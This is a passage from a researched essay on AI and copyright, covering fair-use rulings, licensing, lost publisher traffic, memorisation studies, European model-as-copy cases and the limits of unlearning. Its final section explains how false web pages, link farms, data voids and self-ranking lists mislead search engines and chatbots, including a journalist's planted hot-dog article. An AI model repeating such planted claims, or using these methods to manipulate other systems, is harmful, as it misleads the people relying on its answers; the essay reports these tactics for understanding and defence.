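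Ross argued that it had only used the headnotes inside its training process and had never shown one to anyone. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court accepted that this intermediate step made a slight difference but looked at what the step was for. Ross used the headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, as Westlaw did, which made the use "minimally transformative, at best".

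The court then distinguished the two lines of earlier cases Ross relied on. Google's book search had a different purpose from the books and could send readers to buy them, whereas Ross wanted customers to leave Westlaw. In the software cases, companies copied code to reach parts that copyright doesn't protect or to make programs work together. In a 1992 case, for example, the games company Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console. Ross could have written its questions from the judgments it already had, but it used the headnotes because they were quicker. The court held, as Brinsa quotes it, that "ease is not a justification for copying".

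Ross also pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (That would be about 22,000 headnotes, so the figure presumably covers more than the 2,243 in the ruling.) The court replied that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed.

| Factor | Google Books | Bartz (training only) | Kadrey | Ross (appeal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For Google | For Anthropic | For Meta | Against Ross |
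| Nature of the work | Little weight | Against Anthropic | Against Meta | Slightly for Ross |
| Amount copied | For Google | For Anthropic | For Meta | Against Ross |
| Market effect | For Google | For Anthropic | For Meta, on the evidence offered | Against Ross |

Copyright lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning almost immediately in the pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The reasoning should apply most easily to a company that trains on one publisher's database to build a replacement for that database. The maker of a general chatbot can argue that its product serves thousands of purposes. It can also argue that no free collection would teach a model as much about modern prose as ten million free judgments could teach Ross's model about law.

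The ruling does help authors on one point, because it implies that a product can damage a market in the legal sense without showing anyone a copied sentence. Ross's users saw only public judgments, and the court still counted the competition as market harm. But Ross was a single rival aiming at a single product, which is quite different from large numbers of unrelated novels.

### The cases still undecided

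US courts had not settled the general question by November 5, 2026, according to Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. Two cases involving generative models were then close to a decision. (Whether a model's weights themselves contain copies, on which courts in Munich and London differed in the GEMA and Getty cases, is a separate matter.)

Music publishers want a ruling that Anthropic infringed copyright in the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training on them and through Claude's outputs (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026)). Anthropic replies that training was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)).

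Anthropic also says that it has no particular need for these lyrics, which may help to show that they were worth little to it. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), however, the publishers argue that this claim defeats the fair use defence, since a company that doesn't need a work has no justification for copying it. They filed this argument in August, six weeks before the Third Circuit distinguished necessity from ease. Calling a work essential also carries a risk for developers, because it strengthens the owner's case for payment.

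Judge Eumi Lee heard the parties on October 21 but did not rule (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). At a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). On November 4 a federal judge dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 other songs but allowed them to amend the complaint (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

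The second case combines a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including ones by the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. In September both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI and Microsoft say that models learn from works and don't reproduce them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying that yields competing products.

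Stein sits in New York, so he must follow the Google Books decision and the same appeals court's 2018 decision on TVEyes, a service that recorded television and let clients search it and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court found the search function somewhat transformative but ruled against TVEyes because the clips gave clients most of what they might otherwise have paid Fox News for. Stein's ruling may depend largely on whether he thinks ChatGPT's answers are more like Google's snippets or TVEyes's clips.

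### Fees for training data

Google paid authors nothing when it scanned their books for Google Books. AI developers now pay for some works. Rightsholders say this changes the analysis of the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the work, because a company that copies without paying deprives them of a fee that other developers would pay.

Chhabria called it circular to count missing license fees as harm, because a fee is owed only if training is not fair use, which is the question the judge has to decide. An older New York case suggests a way to avoid the circularity. Scientists at the oil company Texaco had photocopied journal articles, and in 1994 the appeals court counted the lost fees as harm because publishers already had a working system for selling permission to photocopy. By that reasoning, whether missing training fees count as harm would depend partly on whether a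 market for training licenses exists.

The Copyright Alliance says that robust licensing markets for AI training exist. Its examples include OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer in 2023, Amazon's with *The New York Times* in May 2025, and several deals between record companies and AI music firms. In the Ross case, Judge Bibas took into account a potential market for training data. On appeal, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had harmed this emerging market as well as Westlaw subscriptions.

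The list is not conclusive evidence of a market for training rights. Getty Images' agreement with the AI search company Perplexity covers displaying pictures in Perplexity's answers, not training. Developers may also be paying for clean files, fresh news or an end to a lawsuit. Still, prices for training have begun to appear. In 2024 Microsoft offered $5,000 per title for a three-year licence to some of HarperCollins's nonfiction, with half going to the author. This is in the same range as the $3,000 per book in the Anthropic settlement, although the settlement compensates for piracy.

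Large publishers and record companies can negotiate such deals, but a local paper like the *Courier* and most individual artists have little to bargain with. Some artists have instead altered their images to make them unsuitable for training.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to making licences compulsory. It argues that only the richest developers could afford to license enough material, so small companies and researchers would drop out and the largest AI companies would face less competition. Legal technology firms warned in the *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025) that broad copyright claims could let rightsholders monopolise markets. These are reasonable worries about competition, but they don't address an author's complaint that rich companies have used her work without paying her.

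The Library Copyright Alliance, which speaks for major American library associations, said in 2023 that copying works to train a model is generally fair use under existing precedent. Researchers who search millions of digitised books for patterns depend on the same precedents, so a narrow ruling aimed at chatbots could also affect their work. In the Ross appeal, the question was whether fair use protects internal copying by a system that gives users only non-infringing material. The EFF and the American Library Association filed a joint brief arguing that it does, which is listed on ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*.

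Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. The group, which supports wide access to authors' work and was on the losing side, also thinks the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect a wording when there are very few ways to express the idea, as may be true of a one-sentence statement of what a judge decided.

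### Visits lost to AI summaries

For years the *Courier* let Google copy its pages because Google sent it readers, and it could show them advertisements or sell them subscriptions. This was a custom without a contract, and many publishers disliked the terms because people read the snippets in search results and didn't click.

Evidence from Europe suggests that they were mostly wrong. Spain passed a law in 2014 that made news aggregators pay for extracts, and Google closed Google News there. *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Athey, Mobius and Pál) compared people who had used the service with similar people who hadn't. After the closure, the former users read about 20% less news overall, and their page views on publishers' own sites fell by about 10%, with the loss falling on small publishers. Also in 2014, Axel Springer stopped Google from showing snippets for several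 of its sites in Germany. Traffic from Google's search results fell by almost 40% and traffic from Google News by almost 80%, and Axel Springer allowed the snippets again after about two weeks.

AI summaries seem to make people less likely to click through from search results to websites. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, who made about 69,000 Google searches. They clicked an ordinary result on 15% of results pages without an AI summary and on 8% of pages with one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of the pages that had one.

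If the summaries caused the whole difference, they would cut clicks by 40%, from 150 to about 90 per 1,000 searches with a summary. But only 18% of the searches in the study produced a summary, so the loss across all searches would have been nearer 7%. Google's features have spread considerably since then. The comparison may also overstate the effect, because Google shows summaries mostly for long questions, and people may always have clicked less after those. Google called the study's method flawed.

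Ahrefs, which sells tools for search marketing, tried to allow for this. It compared how click rates changed for 300,000 search terms, half of them with AI summaries, between March 2024, before Google launched the feature widely, and March 2025. The rate for the top result was 34.5% lower than expected from the trend in similar terms without summaries. When Ahrefs repeated the comparison with data from December 2025, the figure was 58%. These numbers cover only the page ranked first, and Ahrefs' customers have an obvious interest in the subject. Together with Pew's, they are still fairly strong evidence that summaries reduce visits, though neither study measures how much money publishers lost.

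Online services could replace their sources before generative AI. Meltwater sold companies daily reports containing excerpts from news articles. The Associated Press sued, and evidence in the case showed that readers had clicked through to the articles less than once per thousand excerpts. Meltwater compared itself to a search engine, but in 2013 a federal judge in New York ruled that it was a substitute for the news and that its copying wasn't fair use.

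Meltwater, however, reprinted the agency's own sentences, while an AI summary usually rewrites its source. A resident who asks why the footbridge closed and reads that an inspector found rusted bolts has taken a fact from the *Courier*, as Leval's student took one about Roosevelt. The paper loses her visit just as it would if the summary had copied its sentences, but its copyright claim is much weaker. The lost visit is a familiar harm, but AI summaries cause it in a new way that copyright may not cover.

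A ruling against training wouldn't restore the visits either. Most of these summaries depend on retrieval, so Google could train a model entirely on licensed text and still use it to summarise this morning's *Courier*. Some publishers have therefore turned to competition law. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in September 2025, arguing that Google uses its power over search traffic to make publishers supply material for the summaries.

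### Is dilution a new injury?

Dilution is a different kind of loss, because it can reduce an author's sales even when nobody is looking for that author's book. Writers have always faced competition from people who learned by reading them, and the web brought more of it through self-publishing and sites that paid writers a few dollars an article. Copyright never protected writers from this competition, and it hardly needed to, because a reader takes years to become a novelist and then writes perhaps a book a year. A model removes that limit. Although losing sales to more competition is an old injury, dilution passes the test for being more than an amplified harm, because scale has defeated a protection that depended on slowness.

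Some evidence suggests that generated writing can compete with human writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), graduates of leading writing programmes and several language models imitated 50 well-known authors in short passages. Readers compared the passages without knowing which were human. When the researchers gave a model only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, the same experts preferred the model's writing. The typical cost was $81 per author. Good writing is much easier to sustain for a few hundred words than for a novel, and the readers were not spending their own money. But the experiment does link the gain in quality to the copying of particular books, which the plaintiffs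 in *Kadrey* had failed to do.

Measurements of lost sales are harder to find. In 2023 Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new Kindle titles a day, which suggests that it expected a surge in submissions but is little evidence of what human authors lost. A fall in total book sales wouldn't show that generated books were the cause, since people also read less for other reasons. The best test would compare sales in genres that models write well with sales in genres they write badly, before and after the generated books appeared.

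The EFF thinks Chhabria's theory is wrong in principle. It argues that copyright gives authors control over copies of their expression, and that the system is supposed to encourage lawful competition from different works. Chhabria answers that the fourth factor concerns the effect of the copying, and that here the copying produces the competitor. Ross gives him some support, since the Third Circuit also counted competition from a product that contained none of the copied text.

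Neither side has fully addressed how much of authors' lost sales the unlicensed copying causes. Suppose a developer trains one model on every romance in print and another only on licensed and out-of-copyright books. If the second model's novels sell nearly as well, human authors lose nearly as many sales, and the unlicensed copying accounts for only the small difference. An author whose book was in neither training set would lose the same readers and have no copyright claim.

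## Works stored in a model and given back to users

An author has a simpler complaint if a model trained on their book can reproduce it. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a text as memorised when someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Memorisation happens during training, whether or not a user ever asks for the text.

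When a model memorises a novel and reproduces it for users, it harms the author in the same way as a pirated file, but the mechanism is new. If a reader uploads a scanned novel to a file-sharing site, the publisher can use notice and takedown to have it removed. A memorised novel has no web address to cite in a notice, and the developer may not know that it is in the model's weights.

### Measuring memorisation

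In copyright lawsuits, authors tend to describe language models as giant copying machines, while developers say the weights hold only statistical correlations. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tests these claims one book at a time.

They took passages of 100 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability p that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

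p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

where each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given all the text before it. The researchers could read these probabilities directly from the model, so they didn't have to generate the passage thousands of times and count the successes.

Because p is the product of the token probabilities, it falls quickly as a passage gets longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, p is about 0.5% for 50 tokens and about 0.003% for 100. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, which for 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

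A user can also try more than once. If the tries are independent, the chance of getting at least one exact copy in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance that one try produces the passage, is 0.01, then 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one copy, and 299 tries give a 95% chance. At the researchers' threshold of 0.001, it takes about 3,000 tries to reach 95%, whereas at p = 0.5 it takes only five. Even a small p can matter for a popular service. If 10,000 people enter the same prompt and p is 0.001, about ten of them will get the passage.

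A model is very unlikely to produce 50 matching tokens by chance. If it gave each correct token a probability of one half, a high estimate for a novel it has never seen, p would be 0.5⁵⁰. That is about one in a quadrillion, or roughly a trillionth of the threshold.

Cooper and colleagues checked this by running Meta's Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. In one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the models could reproduce the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Otherwise, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly one in 10 quadrillion. The researchers also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model could complete only a few famous quotations in the book, such as verses from the King James Bible. A high p is therefore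 strong evidence that a passage was in the training data, although the model may have learned it from a source other than the book.

### Which books the models had memorised

The researchers drew 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. They picked 100 at random and chose the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by the authors who were suing Meta. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For each book they moved the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

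Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, was the main exception. It had memorised only about 0.6% of passages taken at random from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer could accurately quote the first figure in court, but it doesn't measure how much of Orwell's book the model had memorised.

The table gives the share of each book's text that Cooper and colleagues could recover in 50-token pieces, at three levels of p. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

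| Model | Book | p of at least 1% | p of at least 10% | p of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
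| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

These figures show that a model can reproduce a book in pieces when it is prompted for each piece with the 50 tokens before it. The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, and it generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

Nobody fully understands why models memorise some texts and not others. Repetition is part of the explanation, since people quote and repost popular books across the web. Larger models also tend to memorise more, though this doesn't hold for every book. The researchers recovered more text with longer prompts, but they couldn't recover parts of Coates's book even with prompts of 800 tokens.

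Coates was also a plaintiff in *Kadrey*, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of his *We Were Eight Years in Power*. This is consistent with Judge Chhabria's finding that Llama could reproduce no more than about 50 words from any plaintiff's book. Fifty tokens are only about 40 words, so a model can memorise many short passages without being able to reproduce a page. A court that considers only the longest continuous output may therefore underestimate how much of a book is in the weights.

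Given these results, developers can't claim that training never leaves copies behind, and authors will have trouble suing as a class if the model contains almost all of one member's novel and hardly any of another's. The sample was only 0.1% of Books3, and the researchers picked half of it by hand. Research published in 2026 found extensive recall in commercial models too.

### Munich and London

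In November 2025 two European courts ruled, a week apart, on whether a model can itself be an infringing copy. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, brought the Munich case. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

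In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), LG München I compared the outputs with the original lyrics and concluded that the models contained those lyrics. The court held that memorisation is a reproduction under German law because the work is physically fixed in the model and people can perceive it indirectly. It also noted that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100%. If each token had a probability of 99%, a model would reproduce a 50-token passage exactly about 60% of the time.

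OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them for patterns. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted that the exception covered assembling the training data. The court held that it did not cover lyrics that remained in the finished model, because keeping them there was no longer analysis. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court.

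The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, said that Stability had trained the model on millions of Getty's pictures. Harbottle & Lewis' *Model Behaviour* explains that Getty did not pursue its claims about the training to trial, for lack of evidence. The training had probably taken place in the United States. Getty was left with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing copies that someone else made, such as a shipment of pirated DVDs.

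In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that the "article" in such a claim can be intangible, so a downloadable model could qualify. But she dismissed the claim because a model that does not store or reproduce any of the works, and never has, is not an infringing copy.

According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the two sides in London agreed that the weights did not store Getty's images. Smith therefore did not have to decide what follows when a model has memorised a work, while the Munich judges had whole lyrics as evidence. The legal claims also differed. GEMA could rely directly on authors' right under EU law to control direct or indirect reproduction "by any means and in any form", while Getty had to show that the imported model was itself a copy.

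The rulings therefore conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The agreed fact may not be true of every image model or every picture. In 2023, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini recovered near-identical copies of about a hundred training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion. Most of those images appeared many times in its training data.

Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal cannot settle whether training a model in Britain would infringe copyright, because Getty had not pursued the training claims.

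### The later European cases

The Munich court extended its reasoning to music on July 31, 2026. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company that generates songs from written descriptions, over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) relays a law firm's summary of the four infringements the court found. Suno had copied the songs in the United States for training, reproduced them in Germany by memorising them, made them available by offering the model, and copied and communicated them again through its outputs.

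The court compared Suno's model with a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which counts as a copy even though it loses some of the original. The court also applied American fair use law to the training, which it could have left to American judges, and ruled against Suno. Under the court's order, Suno faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). According to *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026), Suno must also pay damages.

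The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had not ruled on memorisation by then. In its first case about generative AI, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, accuses Google of training Gemini on its articles and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), delivered on November 3, 2026, is advice that does not bind the court. It recommends treating the questions about training as inadmissible because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and because the publishers' right at issue covers only online uses, which do not include training. Szpunar discusses training anyway, but says that some of his views on it are provisional.

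The Advocate General also advised that a chatbot that fetches and reuses press articles in real time may, in some circumstances, infringe the publishers' rights (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). If the court agrees, European newspapers would have a claim over some AI summaries whether or not the model had memorised their articles.

### Whether weights can be a copy

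Critics of the Munich judgment start from the fact that nobody can open a model's weights and read a song, as Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* points out. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik argues that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction and undermined the exception for data mining. However, Okoń reports in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that most German and international scholars regard memorisation as reproduction. A minority disagrees, arguing that nobody can identify a particular work within the weights.

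People can't read a passage directly from a model's file, just as they can't read a song from an MP3 file without a program that decodes it. A stronger objection to comparing the two is that an MP3 player returns the same song every time, while a model returns a passage with some probability. The comparison seems fair if that probability is 0.9, but much less convincing if it is 0.001 and the user has to type half the passage first.

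*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that getting a protected text out of a model does not prove that the model holds a copy in the legal sense, because the user started the process, chose the prompt and may have supplied much of the text. This is a reasonable objection to some extraction tests, but it has little force when a few words yield an entire novel or when a user just asks for a song's lyrics. Grimmelmann and Cooper also argue that how much a model memorises depends on the developer's training choices, in which the user had no part.

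American judges have rejected the claim that a model infringes merely because it learned from a work, but they had not decided whether a memorised work is a copy, according to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. They expect a functional test, under which a model contains a copy only if it is straightforward to get the work out. They find that result unsatisfying as policy and think it the likeliest under current law. (Lemley has represented AI developers, including in *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, but says he had no clients in July 2026.)

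A functional test would fit the evidence on individual books fairly well. Under it, Llama 3.1 70B would presumably contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Judges would still have to choose a cut-off between the two. The researchers' 0.1% figure wouldn't settle it, because they chose that figure to rule out luck, and whether 1,000 attempts count as straightforward is a legal question.

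### Taking a work out

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives American copyright owners a way to have infringing copies removed from the internet, usually without a judge. The owner sends the host a notice that identifies the work and locates the infringing copy. The host promptly removes the copy and tells the person who uploaded it. If that person objects, the host restores the copy after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has sued. Search engines follow a similar procedure for links. The system has well-known faults, mainly that another user can upload the same file the next day. Google has received requests to remove billions of web addresses. Still, each removal targets a specific file, and anyone can check whether the link still works.

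The notice-and-takedown procedure is poorly suited to generative models. It protects hosts from liability for material they store at a user's direction, but a model's developer chooses what to train on. The model also has no separate file of a work to delete, so the developer has to filter the model's answers or change the model itself.

An output filter compares each answer with a set of protected texts and blocks matches. In January 2025 Anthropic agreed to a version of this with the music publishers who had sued it. It would keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics and investigate any failures the publishers reported. The agreement is probably the closest thing to notice and takedown for a language model, though it covers only the parties to one lawsuit.

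Filtering a model's output doesn't remove stored works from its weights. Ippolito and colleagues also showed in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) that a filter that stopped every exact match still let through copies with small changes. A stricter filter would catch more of these, but it would also block more legitimate quotations. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without a filter.

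How much a filter helps in court may depend on the country. Under Lemley and Cooper's functional test, a model in a closed service could stop counting as a copy of a work if a good filter made the work hard enough to extract. The lyrics would still be fixed in the model under the Munich court's reasoning.

Training a new model is more thorough. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 70B took about 7 million hours of processor time, so at an assumed $2 an hour, training it again without one novel would cost about $14 million. The developer would also have to find and remove reviews, fan sites and other pages that quote the book at length. Preventing memorisation makes more sense. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes a technique that leaves randomly chosen tokens out of what the model learns to predict. The model is then never trained to predict the whole passage, so it is less able to reproduce it.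 Removing duplicate texts before training also helps. Neither method fixes models that developers have already released.

Machine unlearning means adjusting an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a particular text. MediaLaws is optimistic that a well-managed process can do this and preserve the model's other abilities, but tests have been less encouraging. *MUSE* (Shi et al., 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion weights, using the *Harry Potter* books and news articles. Most methods reduced word-for-word recall to some degree, but they often made the model worse at other tasks. They also worked poorly when a lot of text had to be removed or when requests came one after another, as they do for any host.

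Text that a model has been trained to forget, a process called unlearning, may also come back. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper computers. Zhang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before heavy rounding and 83% after it. This is probably because unlearning changes the weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. If it moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, for example, rounding to one decimal place erases the change, because both numbers become 0.3. Deeb and Roger (2024) found that training an "unlearned" model on some of the removed facts brought back many of the others. Both results suggest that unlearning often hides information rather than removing it. These tests used much smaller models than today's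 commercial ones, and newer methods may do better.

An author could ask a developer to measure p for every passage of her book before and after unlearning. This would be a better check than a promise from the developer, but it would cover only the prompts the developer tried.

Cooper and colleagues raise the possibility that an American court could, as a last resort, order the model destroyed, as courts have done with bootleg DVDs. This would be a drastic remedy for one book, since the model uses the same weights for everything else it does. It also wouldn't reach copies people had already downloaded. If Meta deleted every copy of Llama 3.1 70B on its own servers, *Harry Potter* would remain in the copies on other people's computers.

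## False pages written to mislead search engines and chatbots

People have planted false pages to mislead search engines since the 1990s, and most of the tricks that work on chatbots are adapted from the ones they used. Anyone can put up such a page in an afternoon. If chatbots find the page through retrieval, a search engine can stop showing it, whereas text in a model's weights is hard to remove.

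### Link farms and Google bombs

Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them, so a site owner could climb the results by repeating a popular search term hundreds of times. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wanted a signal that the owner couldn't write himself. Their PageRank formula, published in 1998, treats a link from another page as a vote, and gives more weight to votes from pages that have high scores themselves. The score of page A is

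PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)],

where T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A page with many links divides its vote among them. A page that nobody links to gets the baseline score of 1 − d, or 0.15.

The formula works well as long as the people who make the links are independent of the page's owner. Suppose someone sets up k pages that nobody else links to, and gives each of them a single link to a target page. Each of the k pages has the baseline score, so the target's score is

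(1 − d) + d × k × (1 − d) = (1 − d)(1 + dk).

This is 1 + dk times the baseline. With k = 100 pages and d = 0.85, the target scores 86 times the baseline, or 12.9 instead of 0.15. If the target also links back to all 100 pages, part of its score returns to it, and the factor rises to (1 + dk)/(1 − d²), or about 310. Search engineers call such a network a link farm.

Google also used the wording of a link as evidence of what the linked page was about. In a Google bomb, many people link to the same page with the same phrase. From late 2003, a search for "miserable failure" brought up George W. Bush's official biography, although the phrase did not appear on that page.

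In 2005, Google and other search companies responded with a "nofollow" label, which tells a search engine to give a link no credit. In January 2007, Google changed its algorithm so that most Google bombs stopped working, and in 2012 an update called Penguin demoted sites that had bought or manufactured links. Google still forbids buying links to raise a page's rank, but allows paid links that carry the right label. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. In 2024, Google added a rule against producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them (*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024).

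### Data voids

All these defences help a search engine rank competing pages, so they do much less when a topic has only one page. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and the researcher danah boyd used the term "data void" for a topic with few reliable pages, where unreliable ones fill the results. A false page can then come first even when the ranking works as designed.

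Some data voids open by accident, as happened when a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017. Hardly anyone had searched for the town before, but many people did after the attack, and for some hours conspiracy theorists could publish as fast as reporters. Campaigners also create voids deliberately. They coin a phrase such as "crisis actor", fill the web with pages that use it, and then try to get journalists or politicians to repeat it, so that curious people search for it and find those pages.

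A void around breaking news usually closes as reporters publish, but one around an obscure subject can last for years because nobody has a reason to write an accurate page. If the *Courier* alone has reported who maintained the Harwick footbridge, one false page from a rival firm could be half of everything on the web about the bridge's maintenance.

### The hot-dog article

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. According to the extract in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), Google's Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claims within a day, but Claude did not. Some answers included a caveat that the article might be a joke, so Germain added that it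 was not satire, and for a while the AI tools seemed to treat it more seriously.

Schneier's title is misleading. Developers could not have trained and released new models within a day, so the tools must have found the article through retrieval, with no change to their weights.

Germain had also picked a nearly perfect data void, a subject on which no other page existed to contradict him. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's figures for searches on the subject were a flat line. When Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* published a rival article with herself in first place, it did not displace his. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says this was because his claim had by then also appeared in several blog posts and in his BBC report, which said it was untrue. If he is right, a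 debunking can strengthen a false claim by adding to the number of pages that mention it, but one failed copy is thin evidence for that.

Germain also found more serious cases, including answers about a medical product that drew on a company's fake study. Search experts told him that such basic tricks would no longer fool a search engine. This seems only partly right for the hot-dog article, since an ordinary search could well have put his page at the top too. But the reader would have seen whose website it was before reading his claim about the champion.

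Google and OpenAI both told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google changed the wording of its spam policies on May 15, 2026, to cover its AI features, and its definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses. Ticong's *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026) reports that Google said the change only clarified rules it already enforced.

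### Pages written to win recommendations

Companies use Germain's method to promote their products. A firm publishes an article on "the best help desk software", ranks itself first and lists its competitors below. The search consultant Lily Ray, who gave Germain the tip for his story, thinks such lists worked because there were few others like them. Few firms had wanted to show human readers anything so obviously biased.

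Estimates of how common self-promotional lists are differ widely. Germain cites a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for the best product of some kind drew on such a list. In Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, which covers 232,000 citations, the lists make up about 4% of ChatGPT's citations and 10–11% of those in Google's AI Mode and Perplexity. The two ChatGPT figures may be compatible, because an answer can cite many pages. If every answer cited ten pages, and 44% of answers included one self-promotional list, such lists would make up 4.4% of citations.

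Google's AI Overviews often cite a firm's self-promotional list without recommending the firm. Ray, in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, collected AI Overviews for 100 software queries on three dates between April and June 2026. They cited self-promotional lists 323 times, and in 224 of those cases (69%) did not recommend the list's publisher. For "best project management software", Google cited lists by Wrike, Paymo, Celoxis and Kanbanchi, but recommended Asana, Monday, ClickUp and Notion, all of which appeared in those lists. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October that share had reached 83%, and citations of such lists in AI Overviews had fallen by 38%.

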